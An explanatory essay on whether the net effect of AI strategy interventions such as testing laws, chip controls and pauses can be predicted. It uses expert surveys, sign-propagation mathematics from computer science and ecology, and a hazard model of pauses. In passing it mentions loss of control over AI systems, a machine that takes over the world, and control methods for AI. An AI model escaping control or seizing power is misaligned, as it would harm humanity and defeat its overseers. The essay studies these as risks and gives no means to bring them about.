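# Why the net effect of some AI strategy interventions can be predicted and that of others cannot

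## What it means to know the sign of an intervention

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and private funders can steer the development of artificial intelligence away from catastrophe. People who work on it propose interventions such as laws that require developers to test their models and limits on the sale of advanced chips. They argue about how much good each intervention would do, and quite often about whether it would do good at all or would make a catastrophe more likely.

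That more basic argument is about the sign of an intervention, plus or minus. AI risk is the probability of a catastrophe that AI causes, whether through loss of control over AI systems, misuse, war or an extreme concentration of power. An intervention is risk-lowering if its net effect reduces that probability, and risk-raising if it increases it. The word "net" is important, and an example from outside AI helps show why.

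Suppose a town council closes the street outside a school to cars. Cars will certainly stop passing the gate. This is the immediate effect, meaning what a measure does to its direct target. It is much less certain that fewer of the town's children will get hurt in traffic. Children at the gate are safer, but drivers now use the next street, where children also walk, and some parents who used to drive to the door will send a child on foot across a main road. Each of these paths from the closure to the number of injuries is a channel. They are countervailing channels because some reduce injuries and others increase them. To work out the sign of the net effect, the council would also need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the closure. Injuries might have been falling anyway, or the same money might have paid for a crossing guard.

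The council can count injuries every year and look at other towns that closed their school streets. Nobody has this kind of evidence about AI. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, so there is no yearly rate to compare before and after a law. People instead have to reason through the channels by which a law affects the risk, with some help from formal rules for combining signs.

### Expected signs, actual signs and values

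People who ask whether an intervention lowers risk may be asking about its expected effect or its actual effect. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated how to calculate expected effects in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). A $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant has the same chance of success but a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. Muehlhauser was concerned with this higher cost because a funder that requires a minimum return per dollar may have to reject the riskier grant.

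The expected sign of the riskier grant is still positive. If the possible harm rose to 200 units, the expected value would be zero, and above that it would be negative, even though benefit would still be twice as likely as harm. The expected sign therefore depends on the sizes of the benefit and harm as well as their odds, so two people who agree on all the odds can still disagree about the sign.

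The actual sign depends on what the intervention did, compared with what would have happened without it. Muehlhauser's riskier grant has a one in five chance of doing harm, and if it does, that does not mean anyone reasoned badly. Even years later, people can only partly judge the sign, because they can see which channels operated (for example, whether a country that lost access to foreign chips went on to build its own factories) but not what would have happened otherwise.

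The sign of an intervention is knowable when informed people can justifiably be highly confident, before they see the outcome, about whether its net effect will be good or bad. This is a stricter standard than positive expected value, so there can be a decent reason to fund an intervention without knowing its sign. The riskier grant fails the standard because, if it has any effect, the odds that the effect is good are only two to one.

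People who agree on what an intervention will do can still disagree about its sign, because they weigh catastrophes differently. Podcast host Rob Wiblin raised such a case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, his July 2025 interview with Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic. If only a few organisations can build advanced AI, governments can enforce rules on them more easily, and the risk of losing control of an AI system falls, but those organisations hold more power over everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law lowers the chance of losing control by two percentage points and raises by one point the chance that a small group seizes power. Somebody who thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad will favour the law, while somebody who thinks a human dictatorship is three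 times as bad will oppose it, and further evidence about the law's effects will not change that. Karnofsky mentioned that some might consider human rulers worse because they might be more likely than AI systems to inflict suffering on purpose. He also thought that most things that touch policy at all shift the world towards concentrated or dispersed power, and so have a chance of doing harm that approaches 50 percent.

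### How much specialists agree

Muehlhauser turned to this arithmetic because, for many of the intermediate goals Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work towards, he could not tell whether success would be good or bad. These goals are more concrete than "reduce AI risk" and less concrete than a single project. He called the problem "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might allow states with lower safety standards to take the lead in AI. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave less time to develop safeguards. He encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in grants for technical research, though it occurred in both.

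By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very few. They also disagreed about whether slower AI progress lowers the risk and which routes to a catastrophe are most likely. If anything, there was less consensus than a few years before, perhaps only because more people had become veterans and brought more views. He found agreement harder to reach in this field than among people with the same long-term aims who worked on pandemics.

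In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later statement by the same funder, Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020 and reported that specialists now agreed more about some of the worst dangers. They still saw "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how AI will develop and what different policies would do.

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether somebody on a well-defined AI safety project could now be 60 percent confident that it was beneficial, or only 51. Karnofsky thought even 51 was too high, and said that as people learn of considerations they had missed, the figure moves towards "50+ε%", where ε is an arbitrarily small quantity. He was talking about effects on the whole future over billions of years, and said that by that measure even handing out bed nets against malaria comes very close to 50/50. When Wiblin narrowed the question to how the work would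 look in 20 to 50 years, Karnofsky found 60/40 more reasonable. An intervention's effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe is also a narrower question than its effect on the whole future, so the figure of barely over 50 percent does not directly apply to it.

He also granted that many projects together have better odds than one. If 1,000 independent projects of equal size each had a 51 percent chance of helping, the helpful ones would have about a 73 percent chance of outnumbering the harmful ones. The weak part of this argument is the assumption that the projects are independent. Projects that share a mistaken premise will fail together, so adding more of them gives little protection.

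Well-meant work can misfire in many ways, which brings the odds that it helps closer to even. Karnofsky's example was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A promising technique may draw people away from another that would have worked. It may work only partly but persuade a company that the problem is solved. Or it may work perfectly and let a small group use an obedient AI to try to seize power.

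Interventions can backfire in many other ways. Safety research can speed up AI development. Critics have said this of training on human feedback, which made models more useful as well as safer to talk to, and they now say it of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) and of tests of what models can do. Concern about AI safety contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now racing to build the technology. Activists can turn a political party against their cause, and a badly drafted law can raise the chance of conflict between great powers. Work in a field that grows quickly may become less honest and careful. Methods for controlling AI systems might also create an adversarial relationship with them, and might wrong them if they have interests that matter morally.

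A list like this is easy to produce. With some ingenuity one could write a similar list for bed nets, and listing a possible harm doesn't show that it is probable. Wiblin thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of this work will make no difference. But the list does show that countervailing channels are common in AI safety work, and that anyone who is sure of an intervention's sign should be able to explain why those channels are weak.

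Despite all this doubt, there appears to be a striking consensus among experts. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with a statement, and 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent on seven statements, including that labs should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it and that they should commission outside audits.

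Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both appear on the list of respondents, so the consensus and the doubt coexist in the same small field, and perhaps in the same people. The two are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone can be confident that a company should examine a model before release while having no idea whether a national law on AI would lower the risk. On a scale from −2 to 2, pre-deployment risk assessment scored 1.9. The two lowest scores went to the statements that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.4) and that they should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist (0.6). What those two practices achieve depends heavily on how competitors respond. That may explain their lower scores, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons.

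The percentages may also overstate the consensus. Both reviewers for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, rated the paper highly but raised objections, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*. More than 40 percent of the respondents worked at AGI labs, and the sample may have favoured people who already wanted strict safety norms. Some of the statements came from the labs' own practices, so lab employees were partly endorsing what their employers did or planned to do. Lab employees agreed most, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16 for academics. Respondents were also agreeing in principle, and one reviewer wondered whether they would still favour outside audits that significantly delayed a product. Schuett and colleagues had conceded that the abstract wording probably raised agreement and that their selection leaned towards experts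 they knew. The survey is good evidence that few specialists object to certain precautions inside a company, but it gives little support for claims about the sign of an intervention that has serious downsides or involves a rival.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* came closer to asking about signs. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people it had reason to consider knowledgeable, and 107 replied. The survey asked for their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of very powerful AI with good and lasting results, and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. It is harder to say yes just to be polite when asked about funding than when asked what companies ought to do. Rethink Priorities did the work for Open Philanthropy and restricts how readers may share the answers.

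### Chaotic politics or poor concepts

There are two competing explanations for why signs have been so hard to settle, and they imply different remedies. The first is that social and political processes are chaotic, so a small event can change the course of much larger ones. Karnofsky, for example, mentioned safety researchers who did excellent work but lost an important person's goodwill by being annoying. If politics is like that, more research on strategy will not remove the uncertainty. Removing it might require running a great many simulations of societies like our own.

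The other explanation is that the concepts people use in AI strategy may be too loose to support a prediction. One example is "lock-in", roughly the permanent fixing of the values that govern the future. What happens may fit neither "lock-in" nor "no lock-in" very well. Physics, by contrast, has interlocking concepts that people have tested against the world in many different ways. When relativity overturned Newton's ideas of space and time, very few of the practical conclusions of Newtonian mechanics had to change, but a single consideration that nobody had thought of can reverse an argument about AI strategy. On this view, chaos is largely a name for what people do not yet understand. The paths of the planets looked arbitrary until Kepler found the laws behind them. The easiest way to build a simulation is also to start with a good theory of the thing being simulated.

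The example of Kepler does not quite settle the question, because some systems stay unpredictable however well people understand them. Planetary orbits are one such system, since over hundreds of millions of years tiny errors in the starting positions grow until any calculation is unreliable. Good theory let astronomers predict orbits far ahead and gave them an idea of where prediction stops. Better concepts might do the same for AI strategy, but nobody knows how much of the present uncertainty they would remove. Not every decision has to wait for them, because people can sensibly act against a danger without being 90 percent sure of it. But there is also an argument for suspending judgment when doubt about an intervention's sign is deep enough.

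Neither explanation implies that all interventions are equally hard to judge. Four properties may separate the easier ones from the harder. The first is causal distance, the number of uncertain links between an intervention and AI risk, since the reasoning can fail at any of them. The second is the number of countervailing channels. When channels push in opposite directions, predicting the net effect requires estimating the strength of each as well as its direction. The third is the presence of feedback loops, which are causal paths that return to their starting point, as when a country adapts to a trade restriction and so changes what the restriction does. The fourth is the record of past forecasts, because people who have often misjudged a certain kind of effect have less reason to trust their next prediction of it.

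## How the sign of a net effect is worked out from its channels

Causal distance, countervailing channels and feedback loops all make the sign of an intervention's net effect harder to work out, and fairly simple mathematics can show how much harder. Some of this mathematics comes from computer science, where researchers wanted programs to reason about causes without exact probabilities. The rest comes from ecology, where nobody can measure how strongly every species in a lake affects every other. Researchers in both fields draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and mark each arrow with a plus or a minus.

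### Multiplying and adding signs

Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, defined the signs in these diagrams precisely. An arrow from A to B has a plus if B is at least as probable when A is true as when A is false, whatever the state of the other things that affect B. In symbols, Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every combination x of those other things. A minus means that the inequality is reversed for every x, and a zero means that A makes no difference to the probability of B. A question mark means that the direction varies with x or is unknown.

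Suppose that a law requiring developers to test AI models before release increases testing (plus), that testing reduces the number of dangerous models released (minus), and that dangerous models increase AI risk (plus). Signs multiply along a path as in ordinary arithmetic, so this path is plus × minus × plus = minus, and the law lowers risk through it. Suppose the law also shortens the lead that careful developers have over careless ones abroad (minus), and that a longer lead reduces AI risk (minus). Minus times minus is plus, so the law raises risk by shortening the lead.

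Signs on parallel paths add. Two pluses make a plus, two minuses make a minus, and a zero changes nothing. A plus and a minus make a question mark, because the net sign depends on which effect is larger and the diagram doesn't show sizes. The testing law has paths of both signs, so it gets a question mark. If all its paths were minuses, the net effect would be a minus regardless of how many there were or how large each one was.

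When the sign of one effect is ambiguous, the signs of other effects that depend on it can become ambiguous too. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, used the example of a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but hurts a little. Flu and pain both reduce well-being, so the shot's effect on well-being is ambiguous. Any decision that depends on that effect, such as whether to go to the doctor, then becomes ambiguous as well. In AI strategy, one unsettled question, such as whether a longer lead makes the leading developer more careful, can make the sign of every intervention that depends on the answer ambiguous.

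Signs alone can still rule out bad plans. Wellman considered a doctor who can test for a disease, at some risk to the patient, and can give a treatment that has side effects. There are eight possible strategies, depending on whether the doctor tests and how the result affects treatment. Using only signs, Wellman eliminated five of them, including testing a patient and then treating whatever the result. He could not choose among doing nothing, treating without a test, and testing and then treating only the patients who test positive, because that trade-off depends on the sizes of the effects.

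### Settling a conflict with rough strengths

The information about each channel can be quite rough. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) gives a fictitious medical example in which antibiotics affect the probability of diarrhoea in two ways. Antibiotics reduce the probability of typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, so this path is minus × plus = minus. They also disturb gut bacteria, and this disturbance can cause diarrhoea, so the second path is plus × plus = plus. Because the two paths have opposite signs, their sum is written as a question mark, meaning that the signs alone don't determine whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely.

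Renooij and van der Gaag then called an influence strong if it changed a probability by at least 0.30, and weak if it changed it by less. Antibiotics changed the probability of typhoid by 0.34, so that influence was strong, as was the influence of typhoid on diarrhoea. Both influences on the path through the gut bacteria were weak. Since the strengths of successive influences multiply, the typhoid path had a strength of at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, while the path through the gut bacteria had a strength of less than 0.09. The net effect was therefore negative, meaning that antibiotics made diarrhoea less likely.

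This works partly because the two paths are equally long. If the typhoid path had three strong links, its guaranteed strength would be only 0.30³ = 0.027. The weak path might then be stronger, and the sign of the net effect would again be a question mark. Renooij and van der Gaag did not expect any purely qualitative scheme to settle every conflict.

The result also applies only to certain patients, because a drug can cut somebody's probability of typhoid by 34 percentage points only if that probability was at least 34 percent to begin with. For a patient with a sore throat and no sign of typhoid, the strong path through typhoid almost disappears, and the same drug probably makes diarrhoea more likely. Similarly, an AI policy might lower risk only in a country where the danger it addresses is large.

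When rough categories are not enough, an analyst can add exact numbers one part at a time and stop as soon as the sign is clear. Liu and Wellman tried this on thousands of small random networks. Their program needed on average about 70 percent of the steps of a full numerical calculation in sparse networks, with about 14 arrows, and about 85 percent in networks with about 26. The saving shrinks as more things affect one another, so the method is less promising for AI strategy, where many things affect one another and few of the numbers exist.

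### How confidence falls along a path

So far the signs on the arrows have all been correct. In AI strategy each is somebody's judgment, and some of the judgments will be wrong. Suppose a path has n links and that an analyst has the sign of each link right with probability p, independently of the others. One mistake reverses the sign of the path, and a second mistake reverses it back. The path's sign is therefore right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which has probability

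½(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ).

Let p be the probability that the analyst judges the sign of any one link correctly, independently of the others, and let q be the probability that the combined sign is right after some number of links. After one more link, the combined sign is right if the earlier sign and the new judgment are both right or both wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The term 2q − 1 measures how much better than a coin toss the analyst does, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty, and each further link multiplies it by 2p − 1.

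With p = 0.9, each link multiplies this advantage by 0.8, so the analyst is right with probability 0.90 after one link, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. Someone who is 90 percent sure of every step in a ten-step argument should therefore be only slightly more confident in its direction than in a guess at a coin toss. With p = 0.7, the probability falls to 0.58 after two links.

If the links have different probabilities, the analyst multiplies their values of 2p − 1, so one doubtful link can leave the sign of the whole path in doubt. Nine links at 0.99 and one at 0.6 give a probability of 0.58 that the path's sign is right. More research on the nine would hardly help, because certainty about all of them would raise that probability only to 0.6.

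The assumption that errors in different links are independent can fail, because someone with a mistaken theory of how governments behave may get the signs of several links wrong together. If the number of wrong signs is even, the path's sign will still be right, but only by luck.

The sign of a long path is hard to know, but a single long path often matters little beside a short, strong one because the effect shrinks at each link. A link that changes a probability by 0.5 passes on half of the effect that reaches it, so five such links in a row pass on about 3 percent. However, an intervention may have a great many long paths, which together may still matter.

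### How confidence falls with the number of side channels

Suppose that an intervention has one well-understood main channel, which lowers AI risk by about 10 units. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3, so the true effect probably lies between −7 and −13. There are also k side channels. Nobody knows which way any of them goes, so each has an average effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 4. If all these uncertainties are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), their variances add, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. The net effect then has a mean of −10 and a variance of 9 + 16k. The probability that it lowers risk is

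Φ(10/√(9 + 16k)).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent and Φ(2) is about 98 percent. With one side channel, the total standard deviation is √25 = 5. Zero is therefore two standard deviations above the mean of −10, and the probability that the intervention lowers risk is about 98 percent. With ten side channels, the standard deviation is √169 = 13, so zero is only about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean and the probability is about 78 percent.

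The expected effect is −10 in both cases. The side channels only reduce the confidence anyone can have in the actual sign.

Holden Karnofsky thought that confidence in a project falls towards 50 percent as people learn of considerations they had missed. With these numbers, it would take about 10,000 independent side channels to bring the probability down to 51 percent. Confidence falls much faster if the channels are correlated, so that an analyst who has underestimated one harm has probably underestimated the others. If every pair of the k side channels has correlation r, the variance is 9 + 16k + 16k(k − 1)r. With r = 0.5, about 140 channels are enough.

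| Side channels | Probability of lowering risk, independent channels | Probability of lowering risk, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 91% | 84% |
| 5 | 86% | 74% |
| 10 | 78% | 63% |

Channels can also be negatively correlated. If one tends to be harmful when another is helpful, their uncertainties partly cancel, so we can be more confident about the net effect.

The riskiest assumption is probably that the side channels average zero. If each of ten side channels instead averages 1 unit of harm, a quarter of its standard deviation, together they cancel the main effect on average, and the probability that the net effect is beneficial drops to 50 percent. An average that small would be very hard to detect in any one channel.

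### What feedback does to a sign

Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback works against it. A country or company that loses something to a restriction will usually try to get it back. This adaptation is negative feedback, and a single negative loop normally can't reverse the restriction's effect.

Suppose a supplier stops delivering 100 machines a year, and other firms respond by making half a machine for every one still missing. If m machines are missing once things settle, then m = 100 − 0.5m, so m is about 67. If the firms respond eight times as strongly, then m = 100 − 4m, so m is 20. However strong the response, m stays above zero because firms respond only to the remaining shortage, so their response reduces the effect of the cut but doesn't reverse it.

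The ecologist Richard Levins developed loop analysis for systems in which many variables act on one another. *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* (Justus 2006) explains that the analyst imagines a system at a stable equilibrium, gives one variable a small, lasting push, and works out whether each of the others settles higher or lower than before. To find the effect on a particular variable, the analyst takes each path leading to it from the pushed variable and multiplies the product of the path's links by the feedback among all the variables not on the path. The analyst then adds up the results for all the paths and divides by the feedback of the whole system.

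Feedback among the variables off a path can change the sign of that path's contribution to the net effect. The contribution keeps the path's sign if those variables restrain their own growth, but it can flip if they reinforce their own growth.

Suppose a campaign receives new funding, and an opposition grows in response. Let M and O be the changes in the size of the campaign and the opposition from their starting levels. The campaign grows at a rate of 1 − 2M − 2O, where 1 is the effect of the new funding, −2M reflects the campaign's own limits to growth, and −2O is the damage its opponents do. Without any opposition, M would settle at ½.

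If the opposition grows at a rate of 2M − O, it responds to the campaign but also loses members as it gets bigger. Growth stops when O = 2M, and the campaign settles at M = 1/6, so the opposition reduces the effect of the funding. If the opposition loses nobody and grows at a rate of 2M, it stops growing only when M = 0, and the funding has no net effect. If a larger opposition also recruits faster, so that it grows at a rate of 2M + O, growth stops only when O = −2M. This gives M = −1/2 and O = 1, which means the campaign is smaller than it was before the extra funding.

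A sign can also reverse in other ways. A separate path of the opposite sign may be stronger, as with the flu shot. Delays can make a system overshoot, which reverses the effect for a while. An adaptation may also outlast its cause. If the firms in the machine example build factories during the shortage, and the factories are cheap to run once built, buyers may end up with more machines than if the supplier had never stopped.

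### Counting cycles instead of measuring them

In a large system, loop analysis produces many contributions with different signs, and ecologists rarely know how strong they are. In *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003) proposed counting the contributions of each sign. Each contribution combines a path with the feedback among the variables not on that path, and counts as one cycle. The weighted prediction is the difference between the numbers of positive and negative cycles, divided by the total number of cycles. Four positive cycles and no negative ones give 1, two of each give 0, and three positive and one negative give 0.5, so a weight of 0.5 means that three quarters of the cycles have the same sign.

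One example is a five-variable model of plankton. When something favours the first variable, that variable's response depends on six positive cycles and one negative cycle, so the weight is (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. Of the 25 possible responses in this model, eight had a weight of 1 and five had a weight of 0.

Dambacher and colleagues tested how far such counts can be trusted, using 18 models with five or ten variables each. They kept the sign of every link and drew its strength at random from between 0.01 and 1. They did this 5,000 times for each model in each of two scenarios, one with random limits on each variable's own growth and one with strong limits, and analysed only the stable systems. They then compared the sign predicted by counting with the sign calculated from the numbers. The predicted sign was generally right more than 90 percent of the time when the weight was above 0.5, but accuracy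 fell quickly below that. The counts did not reliably predict the size of a response.

This is good evidence that counting can replace measuring when the diagram is correct. The simulated systems had the same arrows and signs as the models, so it doesn't show that people draw correct diagrams.

High weights are also scarce in some real systems. In a published food web of Narragansett Bay, Dambacher and colleagues found that every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10, equivalent to a split of 55 to 45. In a food web from an abandoned field, only four of 36 responses had a weight above zero, and all four weights were 0.10. The researchers stressed that not every ecosystem is like this.

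Fábián (2021), in *Predicting the sign of trophic effects*, later studied six food webs along the Kelian River in Borneo, where most weights were also below 0.5. Fábián compared loop analysis with a detailed simulation that used field data. The two methods agreed on 29 to 45 percent of signs, depending on the site, with up, down and no change as the possible answers. Picking at random would do about as well if the three were equally common. The simulation may also be wrong, so the comparison can't show which method was at fault, but it gives little reason to trust signs that come from low weights.

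### Whether the method works for politics

Economists have long used the same mathematics as loop analysis, because they often know whether one part of an economy raises or lowers another but not by how much. Ecologists have included tourism and other social variables in their diagrams. Political scientists have drawn signed diagrams since the 1970s, but mostly to record what policymakers believe about cause and effect. These uses don't show that counting channels predicts the effects of policies.

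One reason for doubt is that the count depends on how people divide up the channels. Suppose the testing law has one channel that lowers risk and one that raises it, which gives a weight of 0. A supporter of the law might list testing for biological dangers, for cyberattacks and for loss of control as three separate benefits. The count is then three against one, and the weight rises to 0.5, though the law's effects are the same. An opponent can do the same with the harms. Ecologists can count species, but even they often group species together, and Levins could offer only rules of thumb for when to do so.

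The two probability formulas avoid this problem if people use them consistently. Splitting a side channel with a variance of 16 into two independent channels with a variance of 8 each doesn't change the answer. Likewise, one link with a 0.90 chance of being right is equivalent to two links with a chance of about 0.95 each. A person who splits a link in two but stays 90 percent sure of each half has become less confident without learning anything. A large number of links or channels is therefore only a rough warning, because the reliability of the predicted sign depends on how much uncertainty they contain. People who can only count links and channels can draw the diagram in several reasonable ways and rely on a sign only if it is the same in all of them.

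The assumption of equilibrium is harder to defend. Justus points out that loop analysis strictly applies only to a system very close to an equilibrium. The disturbance must be constant, and the system must then settle at a new stable equilibrium soon enough to matter. Few real disturbances of an ecosystem meet these conditions, and AI policy fits them even less well, because AI development is accelerating, governments revise their rules, and the most debated interventions are large.

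Wellman's rules for multiplying and adding signs require a diagram without loops, but not an equilibrium. An analyst can remove a loop by spreading it out over time, so that a shortage this year affects investment next year, which affects supply in five years. Each round of adaptation then adds links, and often a path of the opposite sign, so the diagram represents feedback as greater causal distance and more countervailing channels.

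The sign of a single link can also change with circumstances. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) gives the example of a training session that makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse. If 40 percent of people are fit, the chance of feeling well is 0.39 after training and 0.51 without it, so the sign is negative. As more people become fit, it can become positive. The effect of giving a government more control over AI plausibly depends in a similar way on who is in power, which can change in one election.

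The methods also treat any channel missing from the diagram as having no effect, whether someone left it out or nobody has thought of it. In the earlier example, the calculated probability was 98 percent with one side channel. If there are really six side channels, it should have been 84 percent.

In some systems, the structure alone determines the sign of every net effect. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) describes a class of these systems, assuming that the system is stable and that each variable limits its own growth. The simplest are mutualistic networks, such as plants and their pollinators, where all the influences between species are positive, so helping one species never harms another. More generally, the signs are certain if every loop of two or more variables contains an even number of negative influences.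 Two rival camps satisfy this condition if everyone helps their own side and hinders the other. Supporting one member then never hurts anyone in the same camp or helps anyone in the other.

A single negative loop between two or more variables removes this guarantee. A predator and its prey form such a loop, because more prey leads to more predators, which leads to less prey. A company and its regulator also form one if growth brings regulation that slows growth. Many AI policies are meant to restrain someone who will react, so they often create such a loop. Some individual signs may still be determined, as eight of the 25 were in the plankton model.

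*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) covers the period just after a push, before the system settles. If every path between two points has the same net sign, the direction of the response is unambiguous during that period too. If two paths have opposite signs, the direction depends on their relative strengths and can't be determined from the diagram alone.

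People who disagree about how strong the links are may still be able to agree on a range for each one. Giordano and Altafini offer a test that calculates the response only at the corners of these ranges, which are all the combinations of highest and lowest values. Ten uncertain links have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. If the response has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign everywhere in between. Two people could then agree on the sign without agreeing on the exact strength of any link, provided that they accept the same diagram and that the system stays near a stable equilibrium.

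If the sign still varies, it helps to find where the influences conflict. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that traces an ambiguous result back to the point where opposing influences meet and identifies which relative strengths would settle it. Everything between that point and the outcome can be ignored, because its signs do not conflict. Suppose everyone accepts that a longer lead for careful developers lowers AI risk, and that a subsidy affects risk only through that lead. If the subsidy speeds up careful developers but also helps their rivals copy them, the sign depends on which of those two effects is larger, and further research on the value of a lead will not settle it.

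## Whether slower AI progress lowers risk

Many interventions affect AI risk partly through the speed of AI progress. Safety laws can delay new models, governments use chip controls to slow one country, and a pause slows whoever agrees to it. If nobody knows whether slower progress lowers AI risk, nobody can predict whether these slowdowns help or harm. Muehlhauser found specialists divided on this question.

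The immediate effect of a slowdown is rarely in doubt. A company that stops training for two weeks will normally finish its next model later. People disagree about what would happen in the time gained and what developers would do once the slowdown ended.

### What the time would buy

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made one of the best-known cases for slowing down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) considered two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that takes over the world and destroys humanity. One is to build such a machine first and make it safe. The other is to avoid building these machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Many people dismissed the second as too hard. Grace replied that the same people worked eagerly on extremely hard technical problems, and that slowing down was not obviously harder than building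 a safe version before anyone else built a dangerous one.

Slower AI progress could give safety researchers more time to find better ways of testing and controlling models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of slowdowns, cites the hope of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for this work. Governments would fall less far behind, since they often need years to write and enforce a rule. Companies could also learn from accidents with weaker systems before building stronger ones.

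In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that alignment research would enter a "winter" during a pause, because researchers would lack the evidence to refute plausible but false ideas. She thought this had happened before, when many researchers came to expect that AI systems would rigidly maximise some fixed goal. She expected a pause to be bad for humanity overall, even if it did help alignment research.

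Her objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one. During a pause, researchers could still study existing models, and Amodei, whose argument Gan reports, thinks safety work gets much further with current models than it did with earlier ones. After several years, though, researchers might have learned most of what they could from those models.

### How productive the research has to be

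Gan treats catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and removes no step hazard, so by itself it raises the risk. It lowers the risk only if safety research in the extra months makes later models safe enough to compensate.

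The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considered the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimated that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would fall to about 40 percent if governments capped the risk each company could take. Gan modeled the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and calculated that, to produce that result, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, though nobody has measured how much it actually removes.

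The pause can lower the risk even if safety research is much less productive than that. The monthly hazards add up to 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. At the start of the period, a month of waiting adds 0.00235. To offset this, a month of research has to remove 0.00235/1.386, or about 0.17 percent, of the hazard still to come. By month 15, halfway through the gain in capability, the models are much more dangerous, and a month of waiting adds about 0.053. About 1.04 is still to come, so a month of research has to remove about 5 percent of it. In this model, an early pause lowers risk if safety research is even slightly useful, while a pause at month 15 needs research more than half as productive as Gan's figure.

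Many people think 75 percent is far too high, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. But if all the hazards shrink in proportion, the thresholds of 0.17 and 5 percent stay the same, because waiting also becomes less dangerous. People can therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree on whether a pause would raise or lower risk.

They do need to agree that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. If the lessons don't carry over, as Belrose's argument suggests, the early pause loses its advantage. Gan's model also includes no active rival, and in this calculation the lab returns to its old pace when the pause ends. Critics of pauses question both assumptions.

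### The hardware overhang

Chip factories can keep running during a pause in training, so developers can build up computing power that they have not yet used to train stronger models. This stock is called a hardware overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use it all at once.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. On these assumptions, a lab that paused for a year would have four times as much computing power afterward. If it went back to spending its usual half of that power on improving capability, it would need only about 11 months to make the progress that would have taken 18 without the pause. It would finish about five months late, so it would have made up more than half of the year's delay.

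In *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the pause debate, Scott Alexander explained why a pause worries people. Gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems. After a pause, they might suddenly face a system much more powerful than any they had seen.

This argument assumes that rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress over the same distance. In Gan's model it isn't, because step hazard depends only on the distance. Anyone who assumes this has a reason to oppose a pause followed by a sprint, but also to want slow and steady progress in general.

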